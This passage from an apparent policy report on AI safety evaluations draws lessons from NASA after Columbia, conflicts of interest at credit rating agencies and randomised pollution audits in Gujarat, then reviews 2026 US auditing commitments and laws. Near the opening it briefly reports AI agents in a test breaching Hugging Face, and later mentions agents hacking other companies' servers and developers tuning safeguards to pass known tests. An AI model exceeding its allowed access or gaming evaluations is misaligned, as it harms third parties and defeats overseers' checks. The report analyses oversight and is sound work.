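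OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". It also said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. In August 2026, the month after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, an executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure. The move fits the company's claim that it responds to risks, but also suggests that much still needed fixing.

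The sources are anonymous, and their warnings were mainly about people stealing OpenAI's technology, so heeding them might not have prevented the breach. But if their account is right, a better reporting line would not have helped much, because the warnings had already reached the company's leaders. It might have helped on June 27, when the staff on call let the test continue after an alert. If such alerts had gone immediately to a safety officer outside the testing team, with authority to stop the test, the agents might never have reached Hugging Face.

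A channel for complaints also depends on staff believing it is safe to use. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they allege that the company used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and many former colleagues probably can't either. That uncertainty could discourage others from complaining even if the dismissals were justified. California's SB 53 gives whistleblowers some legal protection. This is better than a company's promise not to retaliate, because the company itself would decide whether it had kept that promise.

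### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, but the mission's managers did not pursue the pictures. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and the managers had come to see these strikes as a maintenance problem.

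The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have asked for proof that it was safe. Safety staff attended the relevant meetings but stayed passive. They depended on the shuttle programme for money and could not do detailed analyses of their own, so in any argument the programme's engineers knew more. NASA had created a safety office at headquarters after the Challenger disaster in 1986, but it did not directly control the shuttle programme's safety staff.

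The board recommended an independent technical authority, which would own the technical requirements and decide on every request to depart from them. NASA headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA set one up in 2005 and soon modified it. Under the later arrangement, engineering, safety and medical specialists can report to headquarters without going through the programme's managers, and can appeal a dispute up to the NASA administrator.

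This arrangement was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew on July 4 and returned safely. Griffin may have been right, and the two officials accepted his decision. Unlike the engineers' concerns about Columbia, their objection reached the person in charge, but it did not stop the launch.

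The shuttle flew 22 missions after Columbia without losing another crew, but this is weak evidence that the reform worked. NASA had lost two crews in the first 113 missions, and at that rate it would have had about a 68% chance of completing 22 missions safely. NASA also changed the fuel tank and began inspecting shuttles in orbit, so nobody can isolate the effect of the new authority.

### The wall at credit rating agencies

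At a credit rating agency, analysts judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and sales staff win the business. Agencies have long had rules to keep the two apart. In July 2008, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission reported on their examination of the three largest agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. All three restricted analysts' role in fee discussions, but still let some key participants in the rating process take part. The agencies did not appear to have taken steps to stop concerns about market share from influencing ratings or rating criteria. In one internal email, an employee described a plan to discuss changing the criteria for certain deals because the agency was at risk of losing business.

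The SEC then made this separation a legal requirement. In 2009 it barred people who determine ratings from negotiating fees. In 2014 it adopted a broader rule, under which an agency may not issue a rating if anyone who helped determine it also does sales work or is influenced by sales considerations. Under the 2014 rule, Morningstar's rating business paid $3.5 million in 2020 because its analysts had contacted potential clients to seek business, and S&P paid $20 million in 2022 because its commercial staff had pressured analysts over the rating of a mortgage-backed security.

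These cases show that companies break such rules, but that a regulator can enforce them. An inspector can check whether a salesperson wrote to an analyst about a rating, which is much easier than proving that the rating was too generous. An AI developer could similarly forbid product managers from contacting evaluators about a result before it is final, and keep their messages for an auditor to check.

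Separating analysts from the business side cannot keep them from knowing that strict ratings lose business. Evaluators at an AI company also know the launch date, and those with shares gain if the launch goes well. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public, which could strengthen that incentive. A developer could give its safety staff cash instead of shares, but the experiments on agents paid a flat fee suggest that the staff would still favour the company.

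### Shared beliefs and the chief executive

Suppose a release needs the approval of both the product team and a separate safety team, and each team would mistakenly clear 30% of unsafe systems. If their mistakes are independent, only 9% of unsafe systems get past both. If half of each team's mistakes instead come from a belief that the whole company shares, so that both teams make them together, about 18% get through. If the chief executive also overrules a third of the safety team's objections to systems that the product team would release, the figure rises to about 22%. The safety team then stops only about a quarter of the unsafe systems that the product team would release.

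Separation works best against pressure on individuals and against warnings that don't reach senior leaders. A product manager can't threaten the career of an evaluator who works for someone else, and an engineer who can report directly to the board doesn't need a manager's permission to raise a concern. Neither protection helps much if the evaluator, the manager and the board share the same mistaken belief, as many people at NASA did about foam strikes on the space shuttle.

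At an AI company, the shared belief may be about the basic approach to developing AI. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned and argued in The Atlantic that the company's culture is broken. He objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures. A good argument for its approach is that real use reveals problems that tests miss. But if everyone at a company accepts some failures as necessary for learning, a separate safety team will probably accept them too.

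The chief executive's power can also help safety. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, which meant it needed stronger safeguards before release. The Safety Advisory Group and the board committee both existed before the breach, so the change probably owed more to the executives' new sense of danger than to the company's structure.

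A board could depend less on the executives' mood by requiring its own approval whenever safety staff object to a release or a judgment is close. Anthropic already has such a procedure but uses it only for arguments about competitors' models. Most of the evidence the directors saw would still come from the company's staff, and the directors might share the company's beliefs. But the chief executive could no longer overrule an objection alone, as Griffin did in 2006.

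## What happened when bond issuers paid for their own credit ratings?

A developer can pay an outsider to assess the safety of its AI system. Bond issuers have paid for their own credit ratings for more than fifty years, and economists can compare those ratings with what later happened to the bonds.

### How issuers came to pay

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower, known as the issuer, is to repay a debt. S&P and Fitch grade bonds from AAA, the safest, down to D, for bonds in default, and Moody's uses a similar scale. Plus and minus signs divide most letter grades into steps called notches, so a bond that moves from A- to A goes up one notch. Bonds rated BBB- or higher count as investment grade, and lower-rated bonds are called junk.

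From 1909 until about 1970, agencies mostly sold their ratings to investors. But anyone who bought a rating could pass it on, and investors who got it free had no reason to pay. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites the observation that agencies stopped relying on investors' fees just as cheap photocopying spread. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. Issuers were willing to pay because a good rating let them borrow at a lower interest rate. In 2008, S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the value of most bond issues, or up to $212,500 for a $500 million issue.

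Bush (2022) describes other advantages of the new arrangement in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies*. Every investor could see the ratings at once without paying, and issuers gave the agencies confidential information. Before 1970, when the agencies worked only from public information, their ratings did no better than other measures of risk. By 2011 issuers were paying for 99% of the outstanding ratings from agencies that US regulators recognised.

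In 1975 the SEC, the US securities regulator, also began using ratings to decide how much capital a broker had to hold against its bonds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024). It accepted ratings only from agencies it recognised, at first just Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Banks and insurers came under similar rules, and many pension funds could buy only investment-grade bonds. This made a high rating worth money even to an investor who learned nothing from it. For example, an insurer that wanted a risky bond for its high interest could hold less capital against it if the rating was generous. In 2010 Congress told federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules, and most have reportedly done so.

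### Pleasing the client and cutting corners

An agency that wants to keep a client can give a better rating than its own evidence supports. Economists call this catering. Even if every agency is honest, an issuer can get an inflated rating through rating shopping, which means seeking several opinions and publishing only the favorable ones. If issuers had to disclose every opinion they sought, investors could allow for the unpublished ones, but disclosure wouldn't stop an agency from loosening its standards to please a client.

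Ratings can also be wrong because the agency did too little work. *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, 2013) models an agency whose effort nobody else can see. More effort makes the rating more accurate but costs the agency money, so the best contract in the model pays the agency according to whether the rating matches what later happens to the investment. The agency puts in less effort when the issuer orders the rating than when investors do. Competition reduces effort further, because agencies cut their fees to win business and the lower fees pay for less work.

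As evidence that low effort is a real problem, Kashyap and Kovrijnykh cite a study that found Moody's downgrades of complex securities followed published house price indices much more closely than any private information about particular deals. Careless work can produce ratings that are too low or too high, but it will tend to favour the issuer if analysts start from the issuer's own account of the bond and lower the rating only when they find a problem.

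### How shopping inflates an honest rating

Suppose every agency is honest and estimates a bond's true quality with a random error that averages zero. Let s be the error's standard deviation, roughly its typical size. An issuer gets two ratings and publishes the higher one, which equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. Because the errors average zero, the published rating is too high by half the gap on average. If the errors are also independent and follow a bell curve, the mean gap is 2s/√π, or about 1.13s, so the published rating overstates quality by about 0.56s.

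The overstatement grows when the issuer has more opinions to choose from. The table shows its size in notches for a bond that is easy to rate, where a typical error is half a notch, and for one that is hard to rate, where a typical error is two notches.

| Opinions sought | Average overstatement | Easy bond (s = 0.5) | Hard bond (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56s | 0.28 | 1.13 |
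| 3 | 0.85s | 0.42 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 1.16s | 0.58 | 2.33 |

Shopping for ratings therefore matters most where honest ratings are least reliable. It can also lift a bond over a rating threshold. If a bond's true quality is one standard deviation of rating error (s) below the AAA line, a single honest agency will still rate it AAA 16% of the time. The best of two ratings will be AAA 29% of the time, and the best of three 40%.

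An issuer gains less by shopping for ratings if the agencies tend to make the same mistakes. When their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the overstatement is half as large as it would be if the errors were independent. But a second rating then tells investors much less than they might suppose. Investors can subtract the expected overstatement if they know how many ratings the issuer sought, but not if an issuer that sought one looks the same as an issuer that sought two and hid the worse one.

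An issuer can shop for a favorable rating only if it can hide the unfavorable ones. Issuers of American corporate bonds mostly can't, because Moody's and S&P rate essentially all the taxable ones sold to the public, whether or not the company pays. Investment banks selling mortgage securities had more control over which ratings became public. The agencies could not rate these securities from public data, so a bank could avoid a rating by withholding information. Before the 2010 reforms, it could also pay a small fee to cancel a contract and hide the result.

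### The year S&P changed its customers

From 1970 to 1974, Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings while S&P still charged investors. S&P then began charging issuers too. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher before S&P made the change. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's.

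The average rise was about 20% of a rating category. This lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Jiang and colleagues found the increase only in bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, their measures of where S&P had more to gain or the issuer had more reason to press for a better grade.

This is strong evidence that the source of the money affected the ratings. Using Moody's as the benchmark rules out explanations that would have affected both agencies equally, such as a change in the economy or the SEC's 1975 rule. The comparison doesn't show that S&P's earlier ratings were more accurate, since they may have been too strict. The effect was also small, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a category.

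A long relationship with a rating agency seems to help the issuer too. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies that had been with an agency longer had better ratings than similar companies but did not default less often. The benefit was larger for companies with more reason to pressure the agency or to manipulate the information they gave it. Investors partly allowed for this, paying less for these companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest.

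### The mortgage boom

The agencies' worst failures came with collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). To create a CDO, a bank puts many loans or bonds into a pool and sells claims on the pool's income in layers called tranches. The holders of the AAA tranche are paid first, and the lower tranches absorb the first losses. In a simple CDO whose AAA tranche makes up 70% of the pool, losses have to exceed 30% before the AAA investors lose anything. If the agency lets the bank enlarge the AAA tranche to 80%, the bank has more of its most sought-after product to sell, but the AAA investors start losing money once losses exceed 20%.

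*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) examines 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, using data from one of the three big agencies. It compares the share of each deal that qualified for AAA under the agency's own model with the share the agency actually rated AAA. The actual share was larger by 12.1 percentage points on average, and 84% of the adjustments were upward. In the fifth of deals that did worst under the model, 42.6% qualified for AAA, and the agency added another 26.8 points. In the fifth that did best, the adjustment was essentially zero.

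The experience of a CDO's managers, insurance and other protections for investors could have justified departing from the model, but they did not explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered more downgrades later. Griffin and Tang found that before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA. After correcting for both the adjustments and the looser default standard, they found that the average AAA tranche had the protection appropriate to a BBB rating. They estimated the difference in value between the two ratings at about $86 billion for the whole sample.

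These results show that the ratings were too high by the agency's own standards, but data from one agency can't easily separate catering from shopping. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) therefore looked at Moody's and S&P together. If both agencies were honest and banks only shopped, a tranche rated AAA by both would have passed two honest assessments and should default less often than a tranche with one AAA. Among 2,790 CDOs, tranches rated AAA by both agencies defaulted more often than those with one AAA. Investors had expected them to default less often and accepted lower interest on them.

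Griffin and colleagues obtained both agencies' assumptions for 716 of the CDOs. The agencies' estimates for the same deal differed on average by 30.3% for default probabilities and by 57.2% for how strongly defaults would move together. Those differences were equivalent to about 10.5% of the size of the AAA tranche. Yet when both agencies rated a tranche and at least one gave it AAA, they agreed on AAA for 96.3% of the money involved.

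The agencies reached this agreement partly by adjusting towards the more lenient one. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P allowed about 7% more than its own model did. When S&P's assumptions were 10% more generous, Moody's went up by about 3.5%. Larger adjustments predicted more downgrades, and the agency that had originally thought a deal riskier later downgraded it further than the other did. This suggests that the agencies weren't learning from each other, because in that case the adjusted ratings should have held up well.

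Banks could put pressure on a rating agency by taking their deals to another one. Eric Kolchinsky, who had managed a team at Moody's, told the commission that investigated the financial crisis that he had refused just one particularly questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Griffin and colleagues also cite evidence from inside S&P that the group that rated new deals used more favourable assumptions than the group that monitored existing ones.

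Shopping for lenient ratings probably contributed to the failure. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *Credit Rating Crisis*, found that tranches rated only by S&P were more likely to be downgraded than those rated only by Moody's or Fitch, which suggests that some banks chose S&P because it was lenient on their deals. But more than 80% of the tranches in their sample had two or three ratings, so issuers choosing a single lenient agency can't explain most of the failure. Benmelech and Dlugosz also blame statistical models that didn't allow for a nationwide shock making many loans default together. Some of the error was therefore an honest mistake about housing, which many respected observers also made.

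### Two kinds of competitor

Before the crisis, many regulators and politicians hoped that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the growth of Fitch, which issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in a typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so they compared ratings across industries and years from 1995 to 2006 to see how Moody's and S&P responded to the competition.

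Where Fitch's market share rose by 14 percentage points, a fairly typical difference in the data, the other agencies' company ratings rose by 0.19 of a notch, as if about one company in five had gone up a full notch. The ratings also became worse at predicting default, and they explained less of the differences in bond prices. Companies with junk ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with investment-grade ratings when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

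In industries where Fitch was busiest, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings overall. Shopping for ratings doesn't fit this pattern, since a bond that Fitch rated tended to have slightly lower ratings from the other two agencies. Disappointed issuers may have gone to Fitch for a third opinion. Becker and Milbourn think that competition made a good reputation less valuable, because an agency could expect smaller profits from future business. The agencies may then have worked less hard, catered more to issuers, or both.

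The finding is disputed because Fitch may have grown in industries that differed in ways the researchers couldn't observe. Becker and Milbourn tried to deal with this problem by predicting Fitch's growth from its 1995 market share alone, and still found higher ratings. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) controlled for such differences and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The evidence that Fitch's growth inflated corporate ratings is therefore weaker than the evidence that issuers' fees did.

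Egan-Jones competed with S&P but was paid by investors rather than bond issuers. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality* (Xia, 2014) examined how S&P's ratings of a company changed after Egan-Jones began covering it. According to the CFA Institute's digest of the study (2014), the sample contained 588 companies between 1999 and 2011. Xia estimated each company's chance of default from financial data and measured how closely S&P's ratings followed that estimate. The ratings became three times more responsive to it once Egan-Jones also rated the company. The market also reacted more strongly to S&P's downgrades, which suggests that they contained more information than before.

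S&P responded only when the Egan-Jones rating was lower than its own. If S&P had just been copying a better-informed rival, it would probably have followed the higher ratings too. A lower public rating from Egan-Jones may have embarrassed S&P by making its own rating look generous. Egan-Jones didn't pick companies at random, so other changes at those companies could account for part of the result, though Xia used three further methods to check that Egan-Jones's coverage was the cause. Fitch competed for the issuers' fees and Egan-Jones did not, which would explain why Fitch seems to have made S&P more lenient and Egan-Jones seems to have made it more careful.

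### The case for letting issuers pay

Issuers also paid the same three agencies to rate ordinary corporate bonds, but the Congressional Research Service notes that those ratings reportedly did not have the problems of the agencies' mortgage ratings. Issuer-pays therefore cannot explain the disaster by itself. For corporate bonds, the agencies could learn from a long record of defaults and work from companies' published accounts. CDOs were new, complicated and different from one another, and banks could redesign them until they got the desired rating. Rating CDOs was also very profitable for the agencies. By the first quarter of 2007, complex securities of this general type brought in 53% of Moody's revenue.

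*Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), from the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends the issuer-pays model as giving investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, those with lower ratings defaulted more often over ten years, as they should. That is a fair point, but ratings have to get the level of risk right as well as the order. If AAA mortgage securities default as often as BBB corporate bonds, a bank that sets its capital by letter rating will hold too little, even if the mortgage securities are ranked perfectly against each other.

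Investors who already own a bond don't want it downgraded, and those bound by rules about ratings may want a generous rating on a risky bond. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that paid higher interest, which suggests that it was pleasing customers who wanted to buy them. Even a payer who bears the loss may have little interest in accuracy, because a fund manager may gain more from high returns this year than he would lose from a default years later.

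The newest direct comparison also favours neither payment model. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared corporate ratings from Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, with those from three issuer-paid agencies. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. Differences between agencies, such as in skill and resources, evidently matter as much as who pays them. However, Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh cite another comparison, in which Moody's was slower to reflect bad news than Rapid Ratings, a small investor-paid agency.

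These results are consistent with S&P's change in 1974, since S&P could be biased towards issuers and still be more accurate than a smaller rival. The 1974 change is the better test of how payment affects ratings, because the agency stayed the same while its customers changed. Comparing two companies is more useful to someone choosing which rating to trust today.

Free-riding also limits how large an investor-paid agency can become. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) models such an agency. Its ratings are more accurate, but other investors benefit without paying, and it never displaces its issuer-paid rivals. Its work can even be a net loss to society, because two agencies research the same bond. In Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model, waste also arises because investors order ratings even when the information isn't worth its cost. Depending on what people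 already believe about the investment, society can be better off with the less accurate ratings that issuers order.

### AI evaluations as the harder case

Examining an AI model is more like rating a CDO than rating a corporate bond. The product is new, the examiner depends on the developer for confidential information, and competent examiners could easily disagree about results as inconclusive as METR's on Mythos 5. In the shopping example's terms, s is large, so a developer that quoted only the most reassuring of several honest opinions could badly mislead readers. Readers could allow for this if they had a list of every examiner the developer approached, with the results of any work the developer cut short.

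Developers can also prepare for a known test. Banks could run the agencies' rating software before they asked for a rating and change the size of the tranches. A developer that has an examiner's questions could adjust its safeguards until the model passes, while leaving it unsafe in situations the questions don't cover. Examiners can keep some tests secret, which CDO raters could not easily do with a published method.

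Errors are harder to discover in AI evaluations than in bond ratings. An economist can count how many of the thousands of bonds rated AAA ten years ago have defaulted. Even so, Becker and Milbourn write that feedback about a rating is slow and imprecise, since agencies first rate many bonds ten or twenty years before they mature. AI evaluations have no equivalent of a default rate. If an examiner concludes that a model can't help a novice make a pathogen, there may never be an event that confirms or refutes this, and developers will have replaced the model long before enough time has passed to count such events. The contract that works best in Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model ties the fee to the outcome, so it is mostly unavailable for AI evaluations.

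Later tests are a partial substitute. If a second examiner with more time gets a model to do something the first examiner said it couldn't do, the first opinion was too favourable. Someone could record how often this happened to each examiner, but the record would take years to build and would depend on developers continuing to let people test old models.

An AI examiner also has few potential clients. If four developers each provide a quarter of its income, losing one cuts its revenue by 25%, whereas a credit rating agency with 2,000 equal corporate clients would lose 0.05%. Bond markets provide some evidence that a client's size matters. Griffin and colleagues cite a study of mortgage securities which found that larger issuers received more favourable ratings and that their securities then performed worse. Investors demanded higher interest on those securities, so they were at least partly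 aware of the risk. People whom an AI-assisted attack might harm have no price they can adjust to compensate for the risk.

A government body or a charity can avoid depending on developers' fees, but it still needs their permission to test an unreleased model or a version that does not refuse requests. A developer that disliked a report could offer less access the next time. Egan-Jones had less of this problem because companies with public bonds publish accounts that anyone can analyse. An AI examiner working without the developer's help can test only what has already been released to the public.

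## Does it help if someone else chooses and pays the examiner?

The evidence from credit ratings suggests that examiners tend to favour whoever pays them. It is less useful for working out how to fix this, because bond issuers still choose their agencies. The best evidence about a remedy comes from pollution audits in India.

### A trial in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler's exhaust, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But factories paid about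 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports an experiment in which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 on the old one.

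The new system made four changes. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges, which were not allowed to audit these factories, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditors' readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

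Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in boiler exhaust. They put 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the researchers had the colleges check factories on the old system too, 59% were over the limit and 19% were in that range. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

The new system cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still put 39% of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system, so the improvement can't be due only to more honest auditors signing up for it.

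Factories on the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than that of the other factories, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the highest readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters, which risked the most severe penalties if auditors reported honestly. When inspectors found a factory at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's power in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% when a factory exceeded the limit by less than 50%.

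Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per factory and the costs at $1,300. They warn that these numbers depend on strong assumptions, including about how much harm the pollution does.

### Why nobody knows which change mattered most

Every factory on the new system got all four changes, so the trial cannot separate their effects. There were too few factories to test each change alone. The only partial exception is the accuracy bonus, which started a year after the rest. Reported pollution at factories on the new system fell during the first year, probably because they were cleaning up, and then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest. But the researchers did not randomise its timing, and something else may have changed at the new year.

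The parts probably also depend on each other. A simple model shows how. Let G be what an examiner gains from giving a favourable report, q the chance of a repeat check, d the chance that the check exposes a false report, and L what the examiner loses if that happens. Honesty pays if

q × d × L > G.

Suppose an AI developer rewards a lenient examiner with another contract that is worth $2 million in profit. If someone repeats 20% of examinations and always catches leniency, the penalty has to exceed $10 million to deter it. If the repeat check catches leniency only half the time, the penalty has to exceed $20 million, which could bankrupt a small examiner. But if the developer has no say over future contracts and can offer only minor favours worth $200,000, a penalty of just over $2 million is enough, even with the weaker check. Having someone else assign the examiner therefore reduces the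 examiner's gain from leniency, but without repeat checks, an assigned examiner could still take a bribe or skip the work without being penalised.

In the model, examiners weigh up their interests. This fits Gujarat, where many examiners seem to have invented their readings. It fits less well with the experiments on auditors and law students, whose sincere judgments shifted once they had a side. Random assignment and central payment could remove much of the reason to lie, but an examiner who gets on well with a developer's staff could still be inclined to trust them.

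The trial has other limits as a guide to AI. A repeat check of wastewater gives something close to the right answer, but two competent teams could honestly disagree about whether a model can help design a pathogen. An accuracy bonus would then reward the first team for agreeing with the second, which may be wrong. Repeating an examination would be easier for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a particular jailbreak works on a particular version of the model. There are also so few frontier developers that someone could repeat part of every examination, not just one in five.

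The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the people doing the repeat checks might eventually have colluded with the auditors. It is still the strongest evidence available on this question, because the researchers randomised the change and measured its effect on pollution.

### Cars and the garages that test them

American drivers in many places must have their car's exhaust tested and can choose the garage that does it. A 2013 study by Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and two colleagues covered 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed a larger share of cars. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. In an earlier study of Californian inspections, Thomas Hubbard found that drivers were about 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed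 it.

Neither study randomly assigned drivers to garages, and a garage with many competitors may serve a neighbourhood with different cars. But the results agree with those from Gujarat, even though a single driver is worth very little to a garage. They also suggest that a flat fee is not enough to prevent leniency. Bennett and colleagues argue that competition is especially likely to cause leniency where rules restrict what garages can charge, because garages that can't cut prices can still attract drivers with easier tests.

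### Who hires AI examiners now

AI developers mostly choose their own examiners. Kalkar and colleagues write that outside evaluations typically happen because a developer agrees to them or commissions and pays for them. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has an interest in the industry's success.

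On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems work as the designers intended. That test is useful for agents that hack into other companies' servers, but poorly suited to a model that helps someone make a weapon, because the model may be working exactly as designed.

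The agreement originally had no dates, but in early December the White House published some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary and include no date for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract with one of its choice.

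Several states have gone further, in different ways. The table summarises the main American laws and proposals. Its information on laws and bills comes from a survey by Kalkar and colleagues.

| Measure | Status | Is an examination compulsory? | Who approves the examiners? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitment | Signed September 2026 | No | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yearly for large frontier developers, from 2028 | Nobody named, but auditors must be competent and financially independent |
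| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No | The state's Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | No | The state's Department of Consumer Protection |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Twice a year for very large frontier developers | The US Department of Commerce |

Illinois requires developers to undergo an audit but leaves them to find the auditor. The auditor must be "financially independent", and how much that matters depends on how the state interprets it. The requirement would be weak if it only stopped auditors from owning the developer's shares, but few of today's specialists might qualify if it also excluded auditors who rely on a developer for much of their income.

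California largely leaves the choice of examiner to the developer. Under SB 813, which the governor signed on September 9, an organisation can become an independent verification organisation (IVO) by showing the state that it has expertise, independence and documented methods. Organisations that want this status must get it by 2028, but no developer has to use an IVO. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Before the trial, Gujarat also let clients choose among approved examiners. Approval can keep out incompetent firms, but Gujarat's certified auditors still misreported 29% of readings.

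Connecticut has a smaller pilot, in which the state can approve up to five IVOs to check AI systems against state standards. A company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful, and a bill in Ohio would create a voluntary licence.

The FRONTIER AI Act comes closest to combining compulsory examinations with approved examiners. It has supporters in both parties, but as of October it had only been introduced. It will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and they look unlikely to do so. The vice president stressed at the September event that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. A separate federal proposal, the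 Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would also require audits twice a year by licensed IVOs, but it would override some state laws on AI. Its sponsors released it as a discussion draft in June.

Kalkar and colleagues describe no law or bill under which a public body assigns an examiner to a particular developer. This is not unique to AI. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

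### A common fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose that the law require developers to pay into a common fund. A fund administrator, independent of both developers and examiners, would set each developer's fee based on how much work its models were likely to need. IVOs would bid for an examination by submitting a plan of what they would test and how. A committee would reject technically inadequate bids, then compare the costs of the rest, and would spread the work around when several IVOs qualified. A developer could object to an IVO that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it could not choose the replacement.

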